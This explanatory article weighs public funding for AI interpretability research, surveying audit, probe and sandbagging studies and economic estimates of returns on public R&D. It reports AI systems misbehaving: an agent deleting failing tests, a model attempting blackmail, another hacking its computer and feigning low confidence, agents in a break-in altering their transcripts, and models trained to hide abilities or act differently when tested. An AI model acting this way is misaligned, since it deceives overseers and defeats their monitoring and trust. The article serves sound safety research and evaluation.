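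The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wants to ease the centre's trouble recruiting experts by attracting talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reports. This would suit someone willing to give up a higher salary for two years, but the centre would keep losing experience as people left. Grants avoid the government's pay scales, although universities also struggle to match what AI companies offer.

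Awards can also be slow. Thirteen months after the White House asked for the programme that became AI Forge, GovSignals listed no active projects. Once awards begin, a team that misses one of the twice-yearly calls could still lose half a year, long enough for a leading method in the field to fall out of favour. Delay does less harm to basic research, which needs steady support more than a quick start.

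Lack of access to frontier models may be the most serious practical problem, but it is less serious than it was. CAISI, as the centre was then called, announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, and permission to test a model's answers may not extend to examining its activations.

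AI Forge has a separate budget for cloud computing and model credits, which covers much of the cost that would otherwise keep universities out of the field. But credits for a closed model have limited value, because customers normally see only the model's output. To study a model's internals, most university teams will need an open-weight model, whose numerical settings anyone can download.

Some open-weight models are now very large. Thezvi quotes Cammarata as reporting similarly readable neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. University researchers with enough computing power are therefore not limited to studying small models.

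Results from open models may not apply to closed ones. The host of The Cognitive Revolution objected that no open model had gone through reinforcement learning as intensive as that of frontier models, and that such training might change how a model works internally. Balsam answered that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed considerably, and that Goodfire had repeated, at the scale of Kimi K3, its work on predicting what models learn. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has an interest in saying that the methods work on large models. A university could check the claim, since it can download the same kind of model.

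### Too few trained researchers

Extra money produces extra research only if it pays for more people, equipment or time. Austan Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that American scientists' pay went up when federal research spending rose, especially for specialists in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Pay rose because most research spending goes on salaries and it takes years to train a scientist.

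Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what government research spending achieves could be 30 to 50% too high, because they counted higher pay for scientists as more research. Companies that had received no government money also had to pay more for the same scientists, so they could afford less research of their own.

How much extra research public money buys depends on how quickly new people can join the field. Suppose 200 interpretability researchers cost $500,000 each a year, and the government adds $20 million a year to the $100 million that others already spend. If people could join freely at the same pay, the field would gain 40 researchers. If nobody could join, the cost of each researcher would rise to $600,000 and the public would get no extra research. If each 1% rise in pay attracted 1% more people, the field would gain about 19 researchers, and a little over half of the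 new money would go to higher pay.

The supply of interpretability researchers is probably less rigid than in the middle case. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for 80,000 Hours, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, says in its profile *Neel Nanda* that he alone has about 50 former trainees. The supply of junior researchers can therefore probably grow quickly. Experienced people who can choose good problems and supervise others are likely to remain scarcer, and a sudden increase in grants would raise their pay first.

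Goolsbee's finding would therefore apply most strongly to a large, short programme that needed established experts immediately. AI Forge has some of these features. Its awards last one year, and only citizens and permanent residents can lead a project, which reduces the number of eligible experts. But the lead researcher has to spend only 20% of their time on the project, and the money can pay for students and postdoctoral researchers, who add to the supply. A separate budget pays for computing rather than scarce labour. Cheaper AI research assistants, such as the one in Balsam's interview that costs $1,000 a month, may reduce the shortage further, though software that runs experiments may not be able to identify which ones are worth running.

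Researchers who move into interpretability also leave other work behind. A grant that persuades a physicist to study language models reduces the country's physics research, and one that attracts someone who was already testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour reduces other safety work. Funding five years of a student's training is less likely to reduce safety work than offering an experienced safety tester a better salary for twelve months.

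## Whether interpretability has made AI systems safer

In 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from mechanistic interpretability "roughly nonexistent". Whether that was fair depends partly on what counts as a return.

Suppose a company's coding agent sometimes cheats by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program. Researchers might discover an internal pattern that accompanies the cheating, but this finding alone makes nobody safer. They might then use the pattern to build a detector that catches cheating more often, or at lower cost, than a second AI model reading the agent's work. The research reduces expected harm only if the detector changes the company's decisions about how to retrain the agent, whether to release it or how to supervise it afterwards.

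An interpretability-based detector that catches an AI agent cheating makes a company's customers safer only if the company could not have caught the same cheating by a cheaper method, such as reading the agent's output.

Interpretability research has produced many findings, including ways to change a model's behavior by altering its internal activations. To name the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, Claude has to identify France without writing it. Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic's researchers found "France" in the activations and replaced it with "China", after which Claude named China's currency. In another experiment, Claude came across emails revealing that an employee who planned to cripple it was having an affair. Strengthening an internal pattern associated with desperation made Claude more likely to try blackmail, and strengthening one associated with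 calm made it less likely.

In a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, patterns associated with positive emotions tended to make misdeeds such as deleting important data more likely, so developers can't simply keep the calm pattern active.

### Finding a planted fault

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which Anthropic tested whether researchers could find a problem in a language model without knowing what to look for. One group trained the model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. For example, its training documents claimed that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong. Four other teams, who did not know about this training, then investigated the model.

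Three of the teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and did not find it.

Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), presents the exercise as a step towards practical use and says that some teams used interpretability tools productively. But the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the result doesn't show how much the tools contributed. Samuel Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was a good alternative in the same exercise. He concluded that ordinary methods could make sense of training data more easily than researchers had realised, so interpretability was less necessary for this task.

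In a 2026 follow-up without that advantage, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from the earlier research. Agents equipped with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions, were better at finding the root cause than agents with other tools, and they could succeed without seeing the training data. This is good evidence that the tool is better, because outside investigators will rarely have a developer's training data. But the researchers who built the tool also ran the test, and a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

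*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. The differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. The method needs a copy of the model from before the retraining, which an auditor could often get for a model built on open weights. A fault that was already in the original would not show up as a difference.

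The UK AI Security Institute's researchers had less success in their own contest. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues describe how a red team prepared five models and trained some of them to hide their abilities by doing badly on certain tests. A blue team could not reliably tell which ones. Reading the models' answers failed because the red team had taught them to imitate a weaker model convincingly. Probes looked more promising, but some of the behaviour the red team had trained into the models could fool the probes too.

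More training worked best at recovering the hidden abilities. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore a model's full performance, without any understanding of its internals. But training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so an auditor who relied on it would wrongly conclude that some of them were hiding abilities.

### Recognising harmful requests

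In a 2025 study, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using sparse autoencoders to recognise users who intend harm. They trained detectors on harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

The researchers had reason to expect the autoencoders to do well. An ordinary probe uses all the numbers in an activation, so it may rely on a coincidental pattern in its training examples, such as the harmful ones being longer. A detector that used only a few recognisable concepts seemed less likely to make that mistake.

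The ordinary probes performed better. A detector limited to about 20 autoencoder features could learn the training examples and handle similar ones, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. The features helped the team spot misleading patterns in its data, which it removed before the comparison. Removing them may have helped the ordinary probes too, but other researchers had already found that simpler methods could expose such patterns about as well. Smith and colleagues gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority because of this and similar work elsewhere.

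Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the same kind of detector under four difficult conditions: few examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Autoencoders sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to the methods a researcher could choose from did not improve results overall. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* acknowledges that promising results had repeatedly fooled the researchers, and that the autoencoders' advantage disappeared whenever the team worked hard on a simple alternative.

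Marks objected to judging autoencoders by the DeepMind result. Even a perfect autoencoder might lose this comparison, he argued, because nobody had a strong reason to think that a detector built from a few clear concepts would work better on unfamiliar examples. He thinks interpretability is most valuable when no data can separate what a developer wants from what it doesn't want. For example, a model might learn to give the answer people believe rather than the one its own computation supports. The two answers are the same whenever people are right, so examples labelled by people can't easily teach a detector the difference.

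Marks demonstrated the idea on a program that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. He and his colleagues found the program's internal features related to gender and switched them off, without using any labelled examples that isolated gender. Someone later showed that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but not that every such problem will have an easy solution. One respondent asked whether the problem would arise at all if developers put as much effort into collecting better data as into interpretability. Researchers have not settled that question, and much of the case for the more ambitious tools depends on the answer.

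The simple probes have gone into practical use. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind separately published ways to make them fit for live products, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026). A company can screen requests with a second language model, but that may double the cost of running the chatbot. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost because it uses activations the chatbot has already computed. If the probe screens every conversation and passes only the most suspicious 5% to the second model, the extra cost falls from 100% of the chatbot's running cost to little more than 5%. This combination can also reduce mistakes.

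This is probably the best-established safety benefit from studying activations, but it may not be a benefit of interpretability. Marks argues that a probe used only to sort requests should count as a rival to interpretability, since nobody learns why the model behaves as it does. A government that paid for interpretability research and got better probes would still have gained some safety, though it might have gained less understanding than it hoped.

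Tools that need no training may be useful when labelled examples are scarce. Shone and Dunlap picked out single neurons by examining which texts activated them and how they affected the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than trained classifiers. The same study found that most methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous facts about cybersecurity seemed to hide the facts instead of removing them. A company that believed its model had forgotten the facts might publish the weights, letting anyone download them and try to recover the facts by retraining the model.

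### Whether reading the model's words is enough

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company can have another AI model check that reasoning for signs of trouble. Interpretability improves on this check only where the written reasoning leaves something out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without saying so in its output. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, descriptions of the model's activations suggested test awareness more than 5% of the time on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these, the model never mentioned being tested.

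The same tool also detected signs of test awareness in about 4% of ordinary conversations, where there was no test, so a result of 5% or 6% is hard to tell from noise. Nobody can check the readings against the truth either, because the only evidence of what the model represents is indirect. The researchers instead checked that the readings changed as expected, and signs of awareness became less common when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

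Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey, at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, methods that read activations will gain an advantage even if they don't improve, because reading the written reasoning, which is cheaper, will become less effective.

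OpenAI still relies mainly on behaviour to assess alignment. *How we measure alignment* sets out three approaches: fixed tests of known faults, observation of models during training and real work, and AI agents that search for new ways to make a model misbehave. None of them involves examining activations. OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which complicates the usual worry that test awareness makes models look safer than they are. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models.

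Interpretability contributed little to the investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what its agents had done. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and could not even send prompts to the main model involved. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and found no use of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". OpenAI's 51-page report didn't use them either.

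A cheaper method, monitoring the model's written reasoning, might have been enough to prevent the break-in. OpenAI said that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day beforehand, but the system was not running at the time. By that account, OpenAI failed to use available tools, and preventing the break-in did not require any discovery about the model's internals.

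But the transcripts were imperfect evidence. The agents had looked for ways to alter them, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of those it checked. It could not rule out that it had missed better-hidden ones. The agents would have found a record of activations harder to edit, though current interpretability techniques struggle with long sequences of actions.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) responded to the incident with probes for reward hacking, which is gaining a high score without doing the intended task. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and says the probes can detect the behavior as it happens. An independent comparison of the probes with monitors that read the agents' words would be more persuasive. The UK government's AI Security Institute is cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026)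 warns that researchers poorly understand how well many of the newer techniques work, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

### What changed before release

Companies publish a safety report, called a system card, with most new frontier models. The clearest example of evidence from a model's internals affecting its safety assessment is Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

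On Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour, one model's failure rate had dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so the score did not show how it would act elsewhere. Jack Lindsey's team found a pattern in the model's activations associated with being tested and subtracted it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and their Google DeepMind colleagues, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to roughly 8%.

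The tests deliberately provoke bad behaviour, so the 8% does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave for customers. Subtracting the pattern might also have caused some of the misbehaviour as a side effect. Even so, Anthropic learned that it could not take the 0% at face value, which it might not have discovered from the test scores alone. The best method simply derived the pattern from one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. The evidence changed Anthropic's assessment of the model, but Anthropic still released it.

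The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that a probe indicated the model was aware of being tested in 8 to 17% of cases. When Anthropic suppressed the internal pattern associated with this awareness, the model cooperated a little more with harmful instructions, but there was little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody knows how much of the awareness the suppression removed. Anthropic also addressed the problem more directly by making its tests less obvious.

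In one test, Mythos came across a file containing the correct answers. A tool that describes activations in words suggested that the model was choosing to report low confidence because high confidence would "look suspicious". Mythos then gave the correct answer with low confidence. Someone reading only the answer might have thought the model was guessing.

According to the same system card, Anthropic found features associated with security risks and unsafe code that were active when Mythos tried to hack its own computer. Blocking those features made the model more aggressive, probably because it also used them to recognise and avoid unsafe actions. Hyperdimensional describes a future in which developers simply switch off the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deceiving, but a developer who relied on these features' names to decide what to block would have made Mythos more dangerous.

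Evidence from inside the model led researchers to a fault in the training data of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to people writing in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model's activations had begun to represent the user as a foreigner well before it changed language. In one conversation a mention of vodka looked like the cause, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the user's question into English but left the answer in the original language.

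Of all the cases, this one comes closest to a changed decision about training, because Anthropic learned from the discovery exactly what to repair. One of the affected conversations involved suicide and self-harm, where a reply that the user couldn't read might matter a great deal, so the fault may be more serious than it sounds. A search for foreign-language answers in the training data could also have found the problem, if anyone had thought to do it.

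These examples affected particular assessments, but interpretability is still a small part of the overall case for releasing a model. One of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage includes about a page of "exploratory interpretability investigations", alongside sections on test results, safeguards and the model's limited abilities. No company appears to have announced that it delayed or cancelled a release because of what it found in a model's activations.

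This may be partly because evidence from inside a model is hard to act on. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* doubted that anyone could convince others that a model was deceptive without showing them deceptive behaviour. A director asked to give up months of revenue would probably want to see the model do something wrong. Interpretability might therefore have most influence when it helps investigators find behaviour that everyone can recognise.

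### How reliable the methods can become

In 2025 Amodei described a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI. He hoped for an "MRI for AI" that would reveal most of a model's serious faults. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei expected AI systems as capable as a country of experts as early as 2026 or 2027, and he thought it unacceptable to deploy them without knowing how they work. He also wanted export controls on AI chips, partly to give researchers another year or two.

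Amodei's optimism depended heavily on sparse autoencoders and the circuits researchers had traced with them. Anthropic had identified more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. On those figures, researchers had found at most about 3% of that model's concepts.

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, considered the research worth funding but did not expect any current approach to make monitoring superintelligent systems highly reliable. He saw a double standard in the common practice of turning to interpretability because a deceptive model could fool tests of its behaviour, since methods that read a model's internals also make mistakes and a model might learn to evade them. He saw interpretability as one layer in a portfolio of defences, which also includes retraining a model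 to be more forthcoming and testing whether it misbehaves in tempting situations.

Amodei and Nanda would both support a grant for better detection tools. If the grant produced a probe that found half of the deception other methods missed, Nanda would consider that a success, but the probe would fall well short of Amodei's "MRI".

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned to practical problems partly because it was disappointed with its work on autoencoders. Smith, Nanda and their colleagues say they learned little from the first six months of that work. They had measured how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations, without knowing how accurate they needed to be to be useful. The team now starts with a practical problem, such as stopping a model from behaving differently when it is being tested, and chooses a task on existing models that would show progress. It tries the simplest methods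 first. After about two weeks of open-ended exploration, it looks for a task that could confirm the exploration's value.

The team wants its work to produce results within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five years. A government that expected powerful AI to arrive much later could reasonably be more patient. However, the team argues that research with regular tests makes faster progress regardless of when powerful AI arrives. It also accepts that more ambitious work might succeed and does not want everyone to abandon it.

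Anthropic's interpretability team had also found it difficult to explain a network completely, according to Lindsey's update of December 3, 2026, but was having more success turning activations into text. Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitors in its live systems, though the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The team also investigates misconduct by models after it has happened. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and Anthropic used interpretability in several investigations into what led to those decisions. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack did not use interpretability.

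The update supports parts of both Amodei's and Nanda's positions. Anthropic uses interpretability in its safety work, which is more than many critics expected in 2025. But with 2027 less than a month away, the company's own specialists say their tools can support other defences but are not ready to replace them. This is close to what Nanda predicted.

### Where the advances came from

Companies produced most of the recent results that bear on safety decisions. Even the Federation of American Scientists memo credits the companies that build the most advanced models with much of the recent progress. Anthropic's researchers could study Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before anyone outside the company had access to them. Their work on these three models does not appear to have depended on a government grant.

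Universities contributed more to the methods. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal proposed training simple classifiers on a network's internal layers, almost ten years before companies published ways to use such classifiers in live chatbots. A funder who looked for safer products three years after their paper would have found very little. Amodei notes that sparse autoencoders came from the older field of signal processing.

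Universities also train researchers whom companies later hire. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels worked with Max Tegmark of MIT on the study that found little advantage in autoencoders. By December 2025, Engels had co-written Google DeepMind's pragmatic plan, and by May 2026, Kantamneni had helped lead Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders. If a public grant pays for a student's training, some of the return may appear in a company's system card that doesn't mention the grant.

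Funding a promising new tool may add less. While Anthropic was developing natural language autoencoders, another researcher, Chalnev, independently invented a very similar method. Anthropic developed its version on frontier models and tested it in audits, but the basic idea would probably have appeared without either of them. A grant for such an idea may bring it forward by only a few months, though that could still be valuable if a dangerous model is about to be released.

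Extra public funding is probably more likely to improve safety if it pays for independent tests of existing tools. Researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT showed that impressive methods often lose their advantage when compared with strong simple ones, and the British government's sandbagging contest found weaknesses in every approach it tested. Outside groups can run such tests on open models and have no product to defend, whereas Anthropic and Goodfire have mostly evaluated their own tools.

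Independent tests of interpretability methods could save much more than they cost. If the field spends about $75 million a year, the middle of the rough range estimated earlier, a $3 million testing programme would break even by moving 4% of that money from methods that achieve nothing to methods worth what they cost. That seems a modest target, given that Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders before deciding that they did not justify so much of the field's effort.

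## What past public research programmes have returned

Nobody has measured the economic return on public interpretability research. The nearest evidence comes from older public research in fields such as medicine, energy and space, where economists have generally found high returns. They have found much less evidence of a return on defence research, which matters because DARPA, a defence agency, runs the main American programme.

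One way to estimate the return on research is to compare an invention's benefits with what the research cost. In 1958 the economist Zvi Griliches did this for hybrid corn and found that each dollar of research had produced at least $7 in benefits. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, point out that economists rarely study failures this way, so the results may overstate the return on a typical project. An argument for AI Forge that cited DARPA's early work on the internet would have the same weakness.

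Studies of the whole economy avoid this problem, because the costs include the failures. Economists usually look at total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a country produces more without adding workers or machines, better knowledge is a likely reason. But it is hard to show that public research caused the improvement.

### Seventy years of research budgets

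American productivity growth slowed after the 1960s, at about the time the government cut back its investment in research. The cuts may not have caused the slowdown, since investment in roads and other infrastructure slowed too. Congress might also cut research during a recession that would have harmed productivity anyway, or fund a technology because it already looks promising.

In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens try to separate the effect of research from these other causes. They collected the research appropriations (legal permission to spend) that Congress gave between 1947 and 2019 to the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). These five agencies account for about 90% of federal research spending. Fieldhouse and Mertens used appropriations because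 agencies can take years to spend the money, and by then companies and investors may have reacted to news of the funding.

They then looked for years in which an agency's research budget rose by at least 5% or fell by at least 2.5% after inflation, and found 257 such changes. They read budget documents, presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each one. They excluded 46 changes made in response to the state of the economy, such as the extra money for NIH in the 2009 stimulus. They kept those with longer-term aims, such as the creation of NASA after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and President Nixon's "war on cancer".

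Slower influences could still mislead Fieldhouse and Mertens. If Congress funded computer science because it could see that computers were about to raise productivity, the grants would get credit for growth that was already coming. To reduce this risk, they adjust for past productivity, existing public and private research, how fully businesses were using their capacity, news about military spending, and share prices in the high-tech, manufacturing and health industries. Share prices help because investors often react to a new technology long before it raises output. The adjustments can't remove an influence that none of these measures reflects, but the result hardly changes when they add further controls or put back the 46 changes they had set aside.

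They followed the economy for 15 years after each unexpected change in funding. They measured each change by its effect on research capital, the accumulated value of past research spending minus an allowance for obsolete knowledge. When nondefence funding rose enough to increase the government's research capital by 1%, productivity barely moved for several years, then climbed slowly and was about 0.2% higher after 15 years.

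Other changes came in a plausible order. The number of researchers rose by up to 0.5% within three to eight years. Valuable patents increased between years 7 and 13, and new doctorates in science and engineering increased after seven or eight years.

### From an elasticity to a rate of return

Research produced only part of that 0.2%. After nondefence research funding rose, state and local governments built more schools, roads and water systems, which also help businesses. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtract the likely effect of this infrastructure and estimate that a 1% increase in the government's research capital raises business productivity by 0.11%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09% to 0.15%.

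An elasticity compares percentages, while a rate of return compares dollars. The conversion is:

ρ = φ × Y / K

Here ρ is the rate of return, φ is the elasticity, Y is the country's annual output and K is the government's research capital. Suppose output is $100 and research capital is $6, which is about the American ratio. A 1% increase in research capital costs 6 cents and raises annual output by 0.11%, or 11 cents. Dividing 11 by 6 gives a return of about 183%. The return is high partly because research capital is small compared with the economy that benefits from it.

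Fieldhouse and Mertens also estimated the return directly, without deriving it from the elasticity, and got 171%. Their reliable estimates range from 140% to 210%. They estimate that nondefence public research accounts for about a fifth of the growth in American business productivity since the Second World War.

A return of 171% means that an extra dollar of research capital adds $1.71 to output each year for as long as the government maintains it. Replacing the knowledge that becomes obsolete costs about 16 cents a year, at the official US depreciation rate. If a dollar next year is worth 7% less than a dollar today, the benefits are $1.71 / (0.07 + 0.16), or $7.43 per dollar of cost. For comparison, the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the cost of legislation, puts the return on public infrastructure at 12.4%.

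Goolsbee found that some public research money only raises scientists' pay. This weakens Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimate less than many others, because they compare the money spent with the output that followed, so their estimated return already reflects any money lost to higher pay.

Their dependence on NASA is a bigger weakness. Some of the largest changes in nondefence research funding were changes in NASA's budget, and a programme to reach the moon is not a close model for small grants to study language models. Without NASA the elasticity is still 0.11, but the confidence interval widens to between 0.08 and 0.20. When Fieldhouse and Mertens leave out NASA and also estimate defence and nondefence research separately, the interval becomes too wide to be useful. Leaving out the late 1950s and early 1960s also weakens the evidence. The elasticity also depends on how fast knowledge is assumed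 to become obsolete. It is 0.18 if knowledge never becomes obsolete and 0.09 if it does so at twice the official rate.

### Defence research and AI Forge

Fieldhouse and Mertens applied the same method to defence research and could not establish whether it raises or lowers business productivity. Their central elasticity is −0.13, with a confidence interval from −1.20 to 0.04. When they estimated both kinds of research together, the defence figure varied from −0.07 to 0.20. The data are also too imprecise to show that defence research returns nothing, and the benefits may take more than 15 years to appear.

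In a companion paper, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, look for a rough answer by subtraction. Jones and Summers estimate that all American research returns 67%, and an earlier study by Bloom and colleagues put the return on private research at 55%. Private research has made up 54.1% of the total since 1947, public nondefence research 20.3% and defence research 25.6%. If the overall return is the weighted average of the three, then:

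67 = (0.541 × 55) + (0.203 × 171) + (0.256 × d)

This makes d, the return on defence research, just under 10%. The estimate is sensitive to small errors because it depends on the difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If the return on all research were 70% instead of 67%, the defence return would more than double, to about 22%.

Their other estimate assumes, as the CBO has, that defence research benefits the wider economy as much as civilian research does, but that weapons development brings it no benefit. Between 1956 and 2020, only 14% of federal defence R&D money went to basic or applied research. The rest paid for development, such as designing and testing new weapons. Taking 14% of 171% gives a return of 24%.

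Under the CBO's assumption, the return depends on what the money pays for, not on which department provides it. The most likely reasons for a low return on defence spending are secrecy and weapons development, which mostly don't apply to AI Forge because it pays for open, fundamental research at universities. If the assumption is right, its return should be closer to 171% than to 24%.

However, none of these estimates tests whether the assumption holds for DARPA's open research. AI Forge's one-year deadline for a demonstration may also push teams from research towards development. The weak results for defence as a whole are a poor reason to reject AI Forge, but its supporters can't assume it will match the civilian return.

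Defence research may also affect how much companies spend on their own research. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied this in industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in individual French firms. They used changes in defence research budgets because these often depend more on military needs than on an industry's commercial prospects. A 10% increase in government-funded research led to roughly 5% more privately funded research. They also found a productivity gain, which Fieldhouse and Mertens describe as economically small.

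In the American data, private research capital rose by up to 85 cents for each extra dollar of defence research capital, peaking after about five years. But in the longer run it fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. For nondefence research, the increase was 20 cents or less. These results are evidence against the fear that public research usually replaces private research, but they don't show what would happen in a field as small as interpretability, where a few companies employ many of the leading researchers.

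### The average return on all research

Jones and Summers avoid the problem of tracing each budget change by asking what would happen if the whole country stopped research for a year. The country would save a year's research spending. If productivity growth depends on research, the country would also reach every later level of income a year late, so it would be poorer in every future year by one year's growth. The benefit of a dollar of research is therefore:

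benefit per dollar = (g / r) / (x / y)

In this formula, g is the annual growth in income per person, r is the discount rate (how much less a benefit is worth for each year it is delayed), and x / y is the share of national income spent on research. For the United States, Jones and Summers use 1.8% for growth, 5% for the discount rate and 2.7% for the research share. A permanent 1.8% gain in income is worth 0.018 / 0.05, or 36% of a year's income, and costs 2.7% of a year's income, so each dollar of research returns $13.3. The annual rate of return is the discount rate at which costs and benefits would be equal, which is 1.8 / 2.7, or 67%.

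This baseline assumes that benefits arrive at once and that research alone causes growth. Jones and Summers also work out what happens under other assumptions:

| Change to the baseline | Benefit per dollar | Annual rate of return |
|---|---|---|
| None | $13.3 | 67% |
| Benefits arrive after 10 years | $8.1 | 16% |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.9 | 11% |
| New ideas need new equipment, which counts as a cost | $4.0 | 20% |
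| Official statistics understate growth by 0.65 percentage points a year | $18.1 | 91% |

They consider about $5 per dollar a conservative estimate. But the true return is lower if some growth comes from workers finding better methods without any research or investment. If half of growth came this way, every benefit in the table would halve.

The calculation also covers all research, public and private, and 63% of recent American R&D spending went to developing particular products. It supports funding research in general better than it supports funding any one programme. It does not show whether a government should fund interpretability over another field, such as battery design.

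### The newest official estimate

In *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, a working paper published by the Congressional Budget Office in July 2026, Campbell, Nelson and colleagues consider a case in which Congress adds $30 billion a year to nondefence research for ten years. Using a discount rate of 7%, they estimate that each federal dollar would add $3.57 to national output over 30 years if the government borrowed the money, or $3.82 if it cut other spending instead.

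The $3.57 is the midpoint of two estimates, $5.15 and $1.98. The higher estimate relies on the link that Fieldhouse and Mertens found between research capital and productivity. The lower one is based on how the money is spent, with 54% going to people and 46% to equipment, buildings and other costs. Campbell and colleagues estimate how much the extra researchers and training would add to innovation, and treat the rest of the spending much like ordinary investment. They consider the evidence for this second method weaker in many ways, but give both methods equal weight.

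Even at $1.98, the research appears to be worth its cost to the economy, although some of the added output comes from people working longer hours, which offsets part of the benefit. Estimates differ on whether research also pays for itself in the federal budget. Fieldhouse and Mertens think it does in the long run, because the Treasury would need only 9 cents of tax from each extra dollar of output to maintain the research capital. Campbell and colleagues estimate that each dollar borrowed for research would increase deficits by $2.32 over 30 years, mostly because of higher interest payments, including on existing government debt. If Congress paid for the research by cutting other spending, the increase would be only 11 cents.

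### What individual programmes achieved

Studies of single programmes can't measure every benefit to the economy, but they can show more clearly what a grant changed. Sabrina Howell (2017) studied the US Energy Department's research grants to small businesses. Officials had ranked the applicants, so she could compare firms that narrowly won a grant with similar firms that narrowly missed one. Winning roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital and significantly increased its patenting.

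This is strong evidence that the grants helped the winners, but weaker evidence that the country benefited, since some of the venture capital might otherwise have gone to another good company. Interpretability startups may also need less help than energy startups did, given how much venture capital Goodfire has raised.

Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan (2022) studied how the same Energy Department programme affected others besides the grant winners. Some states add their own money to the federal grants, so similar firms can receive different amounts depending on where they are. Myers and Lanahan used these differences to measure how patenting changed among the winners and other firms. Fieldhouse and Mertens report that the winners captured only 25 to 50% of the value of their research, as measured by patents, so others gained one to three dollars for every dollar the winners gained. The developer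 of the $10 million probe in the first section would receive $6 million of its $26 million in benefits, or about 23%, which is just below the winners' range.

Medical research produces large spillovers too. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) compared research areas that looked equally promising but received different amounts of money because of quirks in how NIH ranks grant applications. An extra $10 million led to two to three more patents at private companies. Campbell and colleagues highlight another finding from the study, that funding for research on one disease was at least as likely to lead to drug patents for other diseases as for that one.

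A funder who counted only intended results would miss much of the benefit. Danielle Li and colleagues (2017) found that about 7% of NIH grants led directly to a patent within 15 years, but about 33% produced work that a patent later cited. Interpretability research could follow a similar pattern. For example, Goodfire's work on Alzheimer's disease used methods developed largely to understand language models.

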